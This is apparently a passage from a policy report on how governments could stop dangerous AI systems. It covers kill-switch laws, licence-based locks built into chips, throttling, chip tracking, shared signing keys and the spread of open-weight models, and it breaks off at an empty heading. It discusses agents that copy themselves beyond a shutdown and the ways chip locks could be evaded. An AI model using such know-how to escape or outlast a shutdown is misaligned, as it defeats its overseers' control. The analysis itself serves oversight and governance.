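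The British government rejected a similar power in September 2026. Members of both houses of Parliament had proposed giving the state a "last-resort power" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). The Cabinet Office replied on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking access in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing the same models (BBC, quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligent systems to come from the United States, agreed that an emergency block would do little to protect the British. The proposal can still go through Parliament, but it is unlikely to become law without government support.

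This argument is sound for systems abroad. If an agent on American servers attacks a British bank, cutting British users off from the underlying model does nothing to stop it. But a domestic order could work against an agent running in a British data centre, or when a British public service relies on a faulty model. The government's reason is therefore an objection to relying on a national switch for protection from the most dangerous foreign systems, but a much weaker objection to having one. It is also weaker in California, where some of the largest developers are based.

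### Stop provisions in Europe and Korea

The European Union's AI Act already has stopping requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, but a general-purpose chatbot is not automatically included. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can intervene or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

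Together, the two articles require a stop button and oblige somebody at the deployer to press it in some circumstances. Perez finds that such requirements rarely specify what counts as a safe state, how to handle a system that resists, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. A safe state is easy to imagine for a program that ranks job applicants, but abruptly stopping one that balances an electricity network could be the most dangerous option. The deployer's duty also covers only its own use, so one bank could suspend a credit-scoring system while every other bank kept using it. Neither article lets an official order a general halt, although other parts of the Act allow authorities to require a system's withdrawal or recall.

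South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for the "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. Perez cites it as another case of lawmakers borrowing the vocabulary of machinery. As with the European stop button, a shutdown provision is of little use unless it is also clear who decides, on what evidence, and how service resumes.

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of them fully set out how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. These findings suggest that drafting is at an early stage nearly everywhere. The survey covers what the texts require, not how a court or regulator might improvise, as officials did with the Fable order.

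His own proposal would require the capacity to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it. It would also create emergency authority over infrastructure and give supervisors and independent evaluators a right to see the evidence. Lieu's bill includes some of this, but orders under it would go only to covered companies. A firm that only rents servers to an agent's operator would probably not be covered, even though it may be the only party able to stop the agent.

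### The case against a government switch

A government that can switch off an AI service can put strong pressure on the company that sells it. The Pentagon has already punished Anthropic for its criticism, illegally in one judge's view, and a shutdown power would let officials apply pressure much faster. They could also order a shutdown by honest mistake, as may have happened with the Fable order. In either case, hospitals, banks and other users who had nothing to do with the dispute would lose the service.

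The usual argument for a shutdown law is that governments will stop AI systems anyway, so it is better to have rules. The June order had no published text, no stated legal basis and no announced test for lifting it. Lieu's bill would at least define the grounds for a shutdown, require a report to Congress and provide for court review. This is a good argument for having a statute but a weaker one for Lieu's bill, because the bill would not stop the government from using export controls instead when those grounds don't apply.

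The bill also partly addresses the worry about disruption. The Secretary's order must be proportionate, and the department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. A company could lose one capability for a weekend instead of its whole service. The bill gives companies less protection against a mistaken order. A company might wait a week for the Secretary's answer, and longer for a court, while its model stayed off. An order that expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it would resolve much of this problem without slowing the first response.

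Unclear triggers seem to me the hardest problem. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) objects that it remains "dangerously unclear" who pulls the trigger, what it shuts off and when that is justified. Lieu's bill is clear about who decides, but its grounds for a shutdown are harder to get right. Ten deaths is a reasonably clear threshold, but it comes late. Concealment of an intention might come early enough to prevent harm, but establishing it requires judgement about a model's internal workings and logs. The developer holds most of that evidence, so the Secretary would depend on the company for the facts that justify an order against it. Independent evaluators with access to the models would help, and California's recommendations include them.

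### Small firms and private copies

All these laws and proposals are easiest to apply to a large company that hosts a model, and they do much less about a small firm or a private person running a copy.

| Law or proposal | Status | Small firm running a copy | Private person running a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the US House | No, because its revenue is too low | No, personal use is exempt |
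| California's recommendations | No bill yet | Unclear: baseline standards would cover all AI companies, but the duty to demonstrate a shutdown covers large systems | Probably not |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No, the shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled | No, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Enacted | Yes, if the system is high-risk | No, if the use is personal and non-professional |
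| Korea's framework act | Enacted | Possibly, if it provides a service | Probably not |

The proposed British power is too undefined to test in this way, and the government opposes it.

There are decent reasons to leave small users out. Lieu's bill directs the department to consider the burden on small businesses, and an annual duty to maintain and document a shutdown system would be unreasonable for a student with a model on a laptop. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company's agent can do. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, whose agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, would fall below the revenue threshold. It also uses the agent for its own operations and might not offer it to anyone else. The developer that licensed the model might well be covered, but it has no way to reach the firm's copy. If the bill's duty to "stop inference" doesn't extend to licensed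 copies, an order to the developer would leave the agent running. If it does, developers would have to keep a remote connection to every customer, including those like the Pentagon that don't want one.

The Secretary could lower the thresholds by rule, and the bill lists how a developer releases its weights among the factors to consider. Lower thresholds might cover more firms, but they would not cover private users, because the bill itself exempts them.

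General law does apply to people who run their own copies of a model. Perez identified 241 stops in his incident study, and courts and government agencies had ordered 99 of them, mostly without any special AI law. The June executive order also directs federal prosecutors to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, however small the operation. But a prosecution comes after the offence, and prosecutors first have to find the person. Someone who has done nothing illegal with a copy could keep running it after the government had ordered its developer to shut the model down.

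## Controls built into AI chips

Large AI models run on specialised chips, so a government that controlled the chips would not have to find each person who runs a copy. Researchers have proposed building locks into AI chips that would stop a chip from running unless some authority kept renewing its permission, regardless of who owned it. Such locks could also work on chips in other countries, which a national off-switch like the one Britain rejected could not reach. So far they exist only as designs. The US Congress is close to requiring a much weaker control, a way to check where exported chips are.

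### How a chip licence works

A chip licence is a signed authorisation that a chip needs in order to keep working, and it expires unless an authority renews it. The authority might be a national regulator or a group of governments. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed circuit design, which works like this:

1. The chip's allowance is zero whenever the power comes on, so the chip can't do useful work yet.
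2. A circuit on the chip generates a long random number for a single use. The owner sends this number to the authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that particular number with a private key, a secret that it keeps in secure storage.
4. The circuit checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the chip.
5. If the signature is valid, the circuit adds a set amount to the allowance.
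6. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the circuit stops the part of the chip it controls until the owner gets another licence.

A public key can check signatures but can't produce them, so taking the chip apart reveals no secret that could be used to forge a licence. The random number prevents an owner from reusing one licence forever. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an old one would be about one in 10 trillion trillion.

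An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would put the same procedure into firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. The firmware would count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, as a simple stand-in for running time. Owners could store several licences in advance to avoid interruptions. A firmware lock could be ready sooner because it would use security hardware that chips already have, but Petrie warns that a skilled physical attack on one weak point might defeat it.

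### Expiry instead of an off signal

An ordinary off-switch works only if its signal reaches the chip. The chip's holder could block the signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet or putting it in a shielded room, and an authority that doesn't know where the chip is couldn't do much about it. If the chip needs a licence to run, the authority can instead decline to sign the next one, and the chip stops when its allowance runs out. Disconnecting the chip doesn't prevent this, because a disconnected chip can't get a new licence.

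The disadvantage is that a chip can keep running until its licence expires, even after the authority has decided to stop it. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or carry the numbers and licences by hand. By contrast, Anthropic took Fable offline in under five hours. An agent that can copy itself within hours could move elsewhere before a licence lasting days expired. Six-hour licences would stop chips soon enough for some emergencies, but a long network failure could then stop a hospital's chips along with everyone else's.

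If the allowance counts operations, as in Petrie's design, the chip's owner can make a week's allowance last ten weeks by running the chip at a tenth of full speed. Counting real time would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't slow down or stop.

A more basic limitation is that each licence applies to a chip rather than a model. The circuit counts operations without identifying which model they are for. Refusing licences to a data centre would therefore stop every customer there, including those running models that nobody objects to. To stop one model everywhere, an authority would have to make chip owners promise not to run it, find out which owners broke the promise, and refuse them licences.

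### Four ways to build the control

Petrie's design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block checks its own licences and does a simple job that the chip needs, such as directing data one way or another. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without disrupting those jobs. Suppose the attacker had to get past 10,000 blocks and had a 99.9% chance of success with each. If the attempts were independent, the chance of unlocking the chip would be about 1 in 22,000.

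The attempts may well not be independent. A stolen private key or a flaw in the shared design would open all the blocks at once, just as one successful deception could defeat several of the safeguards Colgan and colleagues examined. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block that use different forms of cryptography, or none.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 9,000 logic gates, mostly for checking signatures. At roughly four transistors a gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. This estimate excludes the circuits that would carry numbers and licences around the chip, and the engineering work of checking that no route through the chip avoids the blocks. Even if the blocks and circuits needed several times as many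 transistors, space on the chip probably wouldn't be the main obstacle.

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a proposal from Petrie and other researchers, puts the control in a separate "guarantee processor." According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), this processor sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all the instructions and data that go into and out of the AI chip. If somebody breaks in, the processor wipes its secrets, and it can disable the chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses.

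Because the guarantee processor would monitor the chip's activity, it could enforce more detailed rules than a simple lock could. It might confirm how much computing a company used to train a model, which data went in, or under what conditions the model runs. FlexHEG might therefore eventually let an authority stop one model and leave the others running. A single processor is also easier to protect physically than thousands of scattered blocks, but anyone who defeats it defeats the whole system. Ansari says nobody has yet published an estimate of how much passing everything through a second processor would slow the chip. According to the FlexHEG proposal itself, early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be.

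The cheapest option is to reuse counters that chips already have. An H100 tracks its calculations, memory use and power, and a manufacturer could add a limit that depends on the licence. But engineers added these counters for debugging, and the counters are accessible through the chip's firmware. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined opponent. He suggests using it for domestic rules, where the companies running the chips cooperate, and developing guarantee processors for agreements between countries that don't trust each other.

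Slowing a chip is an alternative to stopping it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested this idea in a simulation of Nvidia's A100. A language model first processes the user's prompt and then produces its answer piece by piece. The two phases make different use of the L2 cache, a store of data on the chip. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance on the prompt by up to 80% but barely affected the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly reduced performance on the answer instead.

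An 80% loss of performance means that a job takes five times as long, so an attack that would have taken two hours would take ten. The extra hardware is negligible, and the slowdown settles within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond at a billion or more cycles a second. Other kinds of work on the same chip may slow down much less. But the controls act on a type of computation, so if two people ran language models on a throttled chip, both models would slow down, whatever each person was using theirs for.

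Throttling also needs a trigger, and Ma and Forzani leave open how to detect a dangerous model. They discuss putting a detector on the chip itself, which would depend on advances in understanding what models are doing internally. They also discuss using a signed message from an outside authority, but an opponent might block it, as they might any off signal.

An expired licence could be the trigger instead. Ansari cites a scheme from RAND in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. A copy of a model that normally runs on eight chips would then need at least 800 to work at the same speed. This would seriously hinder a small holdout but still let an honest owner do a little essential work while waiting for a new licence.

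### How ready the designs are

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms in April 2026 and rated each for technical feasibility. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and "requires R&D" means that it is plausible but has no working prototype. "Speculative" means that nobody has set out a clear way to build it. Some of the ratings most relevant to stopping AI are these:

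| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| A cloud company cuts off a customer | Deployable now |
| Inspectors visit a data centre | Deployable now |
| Software checks roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| A chip measures how much computing it does | Requires R&D |
| A chip contains its own off-switch | Requires R&D |
| An authority slows or disables chips remotely | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
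| Several parties must sign before a training run can start | Speculative |

The mechanisms available today require a cooperative cloud company or an inspector with physical access. Mechanisms that could stop an unwilling owner remotely are years away. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that the chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If the firms started at the beginning of 2027, the chips would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

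The ratings reflect published research, so a chip company may be further along in private. But the estimate assumes that leading companies want to do the work. Those companies could also lose the ability to impose the controls. A worldwide rule would be practical because three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominated the production of advanced chips as of 2023. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than it would take to develop the controls.

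### Chips without locks

A new rule about AI chips would not change chips already in use. Suppose that from some date every new AI chip has a lock, that nobody retires an old chip, and that the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the share of computing power without a lock is 1/*g*ᵗ.

| Years since locks became standard | Stock grows 50% a year | Stock doubles every year | Stock doubles every six months |
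|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 25% | 6% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |

The fastest of these three growth rates is Ansari's figure for the computing power used to train the most advanced systems, and the other two are assumptions. The stock of chips in use probably grows more slowly than that computing power, which has grown partly because training runs have become longer and companies have devoted more of their chips to a single run.

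A falling share can be misleading, because the amount of computing power without a lock doesn't fall in this example. That amount also grows while engineers develop the locks, so starting early matters a great deal. If the stock doubles every year, 18 months of development would leave 2.8 times today's computing power permanently without locks, and four years would leave 16 times.

Chips fail, and owners replace them with ones that do more work for the same electricity. But a lock on new chips would give some people a reason to keep their old chips or pay more for second-hand ones.

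A developer limited to old chips would fall behind in training new systems, but it could still run a finished model, which takes far fewer chips. Petrie's stated aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, mainly by a well-funded group working in secret with perhaps a billion dollars. Someone who has a few dozen old chips, or unlocks a few new ones, could keep a copy of a large model running with far fewer chips than that, and models small enough for home computers need no data-centre chips at all. Chip locks are therefore much better suited to enforcing a limit on training than to shutting down a model that many people already have.

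### The Chip Security Act

Congress has moved towards controls on chips more because of smuggling than because of concern about losing control of AI. US export rules restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but some chips get there through other countries. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped smuggle Nvidia products to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The report doesn't say how many chips may have been smuggled, which better tracking could help establish.

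Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment for covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

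The mechanism could be software, firmware or hardware, but the March text also accepts a physical measure, such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would choose among the options. Rehman, who writes as a non-lawyer, points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive. This criticism is fair, because an audit is unlikely to catch a smuggler who can plan around it.

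In July, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. China's government denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico).

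The text of the defence bill came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. The Business Times confirmed the next day that the Chip Security Act was in the House's final version, and expected Congress to pass the measures within days. The measures were not law as of 9 December.

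The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. These licences are legal permits for exporters, unrelated to the cryptographic licences in Petrie's design.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

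Nvidia's conduct since then supports Foster. It already had a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. At the start of December it said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool to verify the identity and location of its products, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). That shows the company thinks tracking works well enough with customers who cooperate. It is weaker evidence that tracking would work against a smuggler who controls the building and the network.

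Researchers' favoured method for checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a signed message from a server whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because networks also cause delays. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at finding one that isn't. Ansari cites a study by Brass and Aarne that puts the cost of the method, using a few dozen servers, at less than $1 million over several years. He considers the software version near-term, but says that hardware able to resist serious tampering requires R&D.

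The industry's objection therefore seems weak against a simple location check, and weaker still against a law that would accept audits. It is stronger against any demand that tracking work even against a skilled opponent.

If a chip fails to verify its location, officials can investigate the buyer or block further sales, but the chip keeps running whatever its holder wants. The March text also covers only chips that go abroad, so it wouldn't stop an American from running a model after a shutdown order. A tracking rule could become part of a lock if chips stopped working whenever they couldn't verify their location, which Brass and Aarne call "region locking". The provisions that Rehman quotes require only verification.

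Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. Depending on its details, it might be the first bill to require something close to a chip licence. It would still have to deal with every chip sold before it took effect.

### Who holds the keys

Whoever signs the licences can stop the chips by not renewing them. A foreign buyer might reasonably worry about that, especially after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of Fable and Mythos without publishing the order. A similar order on chip licences could stop a country's own data centres, including those running models its researchers built. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disablement and expects many states to find it unacceptable. They could buy chips from a supplier that doesn't require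 licences, which would weaken the control for everyone.

One answer is to divide the power to sign licences among several keyholders. Suppose five governments each hold a key and a licence needs three signatures. A thief would have to steal three keys to run chips freely, and three governments would have to refuse to sign before anyone's chips stopped. If a licence needed all five signatures, a thief would have to steal every key, but any one government could stop all the chips. In general, with *n* keyholders and *k* required signatures, unauthorised use takes *k* stolen keys and a stoppage takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Raising *k* protects better against theft but makes it easier for a few governments to cut off everyone else. An attacker could also persuade keyholders to sign instead of stealing their keys.

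Shared keys would reduce the risk that one government abuses its position, but they wouldn't fully reassure foreign buyers. A country with one key out of five could still lose the use of its chips if three of the others refused, and a country with no key would depend entirely on the keyholders. Giving each country sole control over the chips on its own territory would remove most of the distrust, but its government could then keep a system running that everyone else wanted to stop. According to Ansari, nobody has designed a shared-key arrangement in detail. One open question is what should happen when a keyholder doesn't reply, because if licences expire, failing to reply has the same effect as refusing.

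The signing system is also a single point of failure. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, and one who stole enough of them could issue unlimited licences. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in different places, storing the keys in secure hardware, and giving different batches of chips different keys so that one theft wouldn't unlock them all. These standard precautions would make a disaster much less likely, but the consequences of a mistake would be unusually large, since a fault at one authority could stop chips in thousands of otherwise unrelated data centres.

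Running the system would probably cost more than adding the transistors. If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks that needed two licences a day, the authority would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. Computers can sign that many, but they would need constant access to the keys, which makes the keys harder to protect. A design with one guarantee processor per chip would need only 2 million licences a day on the same schedule. This seems a fairly strong practical argument for FlexHEG, or at least for fewer blocks.

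Buyers may also suspect that a chip with a government lock can spy on them or interfere with their calculations. The FlexHEG proposal recommends basing the guarantee processor on published designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, so that outsiders can look for hidden functions. They would also have to check that the finished chips match the design. Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample. If someone had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, though inspectors would still have to recognise the change. These checks could show that the lock does only what its makers say. They could not prevent a government from refusing a licence for a bad reason, because the lock is designed to enforce refusals. Protection against that would have to come from law, such as published grounds for a refusal and a quick appeal.

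A government with physical access to the chips, its own experts and perhaps a role in making them might eventually defeat any lock. Ansari argues that the chips don't have to resist tampering perfectly, as long as tampering leaves evidence. He compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material to weapons but can make it hard to do in secret.

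Tamper evidence is a sensible standard for a treaty, provided that inspectors can reach the chips and the other members are prepared to respond. A government that values its place in the agreement, or a cloud company that needs its next shipment of chips, has a lot to lose if inspectors find a broken seal. The standard is much less useful against a holdout who has already decided to defy a shutdown and doesn't mind who knows it. The authorities would know where to look, but they would still need another way to stop the machine.

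## Models that anyone can download and run

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can become a holdout, and the authorities will usually not know who has a copy. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer has no connection to cut.

### What a developer can do after a release

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that developers who publish a model's weights permanently lose the ability to watch for misuse, repair safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. This is because people can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines.

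People also adapt the copies they download, for example by training them further or compressing them. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 of these adapted versions, called derivatives, of Alibaba's Qwen models on the hosting site Hugging Face. A website can automatically recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but further training changes the numbers in the file, so the same check would miss a derivative.

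A developer that regrets releasing a model can stop publishing updates, close its own hosted version, and ask sites like Hugging Face to delete the files, but existing copies will keep working. It can also put stricter terms on future versions, but some common licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable for anything already released under them.

These steps, combined with a government order, might still end much of a model's use. Large models are expensive and difficult to run, so many businesses pay other companies to run them, and those companies would probably obey an order. The remaining copies would belong to people who have the hardware and want to keep using the model.

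### How far open models trail closed ones

If a government orders a hosted model shut down because of what it can do, people lose access to that ability only until someone publishes an open model that can do the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

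Epoch's estimate uses an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The delay was the time between the two dates. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch repeatedly recalculated the index from random samples of the test scores. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations.

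This rule is lenient. Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so the open model could still count as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average delay rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

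Epoch thinks its figure may be too low. Open models do relatively worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them to public tests, and the index leaves out unreleased closed models. A separate analysis of 17 tests in 2026 found that open models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse.

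Most other recent measurements, including those in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, fall within this range.

| Ability tested | Date | Delay behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| General ability, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Individual hacking tasks, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
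| Complete simulated cyberattacks, AISI | July 2026 | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber ability, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level that the best open models have now. Today's best closed model may keep its lead for a longer or shorter time. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

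According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American AI developer had reported by September that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been too dangerous for general release. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had judged GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, to be well behind the strongest closed American models in this area.

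Fable and Mythos 5, for example, were withdrawn in June 2026. If the government had kept both models off permanently, and open models had trailed them by 4 to 10 months, somebody could have published an open equivalent between October 2026 and April 2027, and no order to Anthropic would have affected it.

### How much hardware a copy needs

A person who has the weights also needs enough memory to hold them. A model's size is the number of parameters, or individual numbers, in its weights. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Compressing each one to 4 bits, or half a byte, cuts the memory needed to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality.

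In an August 2025 study of what people could run at home, Epoch AI estimated the requirement as:

memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + cache + overhead

The cache holds the model's working record of the conversation, and the overhead covers the software that runs the model. Epoch used 0.54 bytes per parameter rather than 0.5 because compressed files contain some extra data.

Two open models from 2026 show how widely such models vary in size. Google's *Gemma 4 31B* page lists that model among the sizes meant for consumer graphics cards and workstations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page describes a model about 90 times as large, whose full weights can also be downloaded.

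| | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 31 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights at 0.5 bytes each | 15.5 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Weights at 0.54 bytes each | 16.7 GB | 1,512 GB |
| Hardware that can hold the weights | One 32 GB gaming card | 18 or 19 chips with 80 GB each, or 6 with 288 GB |

Epoch adds about 9 GB for the cache and overhead, so Gemma needs roughly 26 GB in total. That fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost less than $2,500 in August 2025. Longer conversations need a larger cache.

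Kimi K3 would normally run on a small rack of data-centre equipment. AI servers usually hold eight chips, so someone using 80 GB chips would probably want three servers, which would leave room for the cache. The model could also run without AI chips, on a computer with enough ordinary memory. It uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. The computer would therefore have to read about 56 GB per token. At 500 GB a second, it could produce at most nine tokens a second, which is enough for one patient person but far too slow for serving thousands of customers.

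### How long chip controls could help

Controls on data-centre chips can't restrict the use of Gemma 4 31B, which doesn't need one. They could restrict most practical uses of Kimi K3, but a few dozen chips are enough to run it and are easy to overlook. Petrie's threshold of 10,000 chips would be enough for over 500 copies. Locked chips also may not be widespread before 2032.

Smaller models also improve. Kimi K3 will always need about 1,400 GB at half a byte per parameter, but a later model may do the same work in far less memory. Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on one gaming card trailed the best closed models by an average of 6.3 to 7.4 months on three measures and 12.4 months on a fourth, which ranks models by users' preferences. Epoch cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer.

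As of late November 2026, Epoch's list included no newer estimate for gaming cards, but Gemma allows a rough check. It came out in April 2026 and scored 85.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, according to the reference site cheatsheets.zip. In Epoch's data, a closed model had passed that score in March 2025, about a year earlier. This suggests a delay at the long end of Epoch's range, but the evidence is weak because the best models' scores on this test are close together and another small model may have reached that score before Gemma.

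If a closed model reaches a new level of ability in January and these delays hold, an open model that needs data-centre hardware will match it between May and November, and one that fits on a gaming card will match it between July and the following January. Chip locks would be most useful against open copies between those two events, a period that may last only a few months. That period would be longer if small models are falling further behind, or if some abilities, such as running a long cyberattack without help, turn out to need a large model.

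Even then, locks on chips could limit how many copies of a model someone can run. One gaming card can run one copy of a small model, or a few, while an operation with thousands of agents would need many more cards or a data centre. So these locks might keep a dangerous ability from spreading cheaply at large scale, even when they can't keep it from individuals.

### American companies that use Chinese models

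Many of the best open models are Chinese, and American companies have built them into their products. On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). They looked at Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

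Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day and in another system that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. It also reports that DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models, which DoorDash defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, and that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one company may download a model repeatedly and another may serve millions of people from a single copy.

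Anysphere built Composer 2, its main model for Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. If a government had wanted to stop Moonshot's model before then, it would have had no obvious reason to contact Anysphere.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairs' warning that if these models become established, removing them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairs compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American phone companies kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. But in the same foreword, the chairs write that replacing AI models and their derivatives "can take months of work".

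DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, and that it could switch most other uses to a different model almost immediately. The company was under investigation and had an interest in making its dependence look small. Even so, months seem better supported than years for a single company that knows which models it uses. Replacing a model across the whole economy might take years, because suppliers can include it in other products under a new name, and each company would first have to find out that it was using the model.

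Switching a model off is much faster than replacing it. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on service providers' machines in the United States, so it or the providers could probably stop them the same day. Airbnb would then need another way to handle the 80,000 daily interactions. After an emergency shutdown, restoring a service properly would take the six months that DoorDash mentioned, which gives a company a strong reason to ask for a delay or an exemption.

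The chairs recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models that a product contains. The list would help companies obey a shutdown order by showing them what to switch off, but it would do nothing about private copies. Downloaded weights have "no port of entry to block", as eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* points out, so customs officers can't stop them the way they can stop a shipment of Huawei radios.

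### The case for open weights

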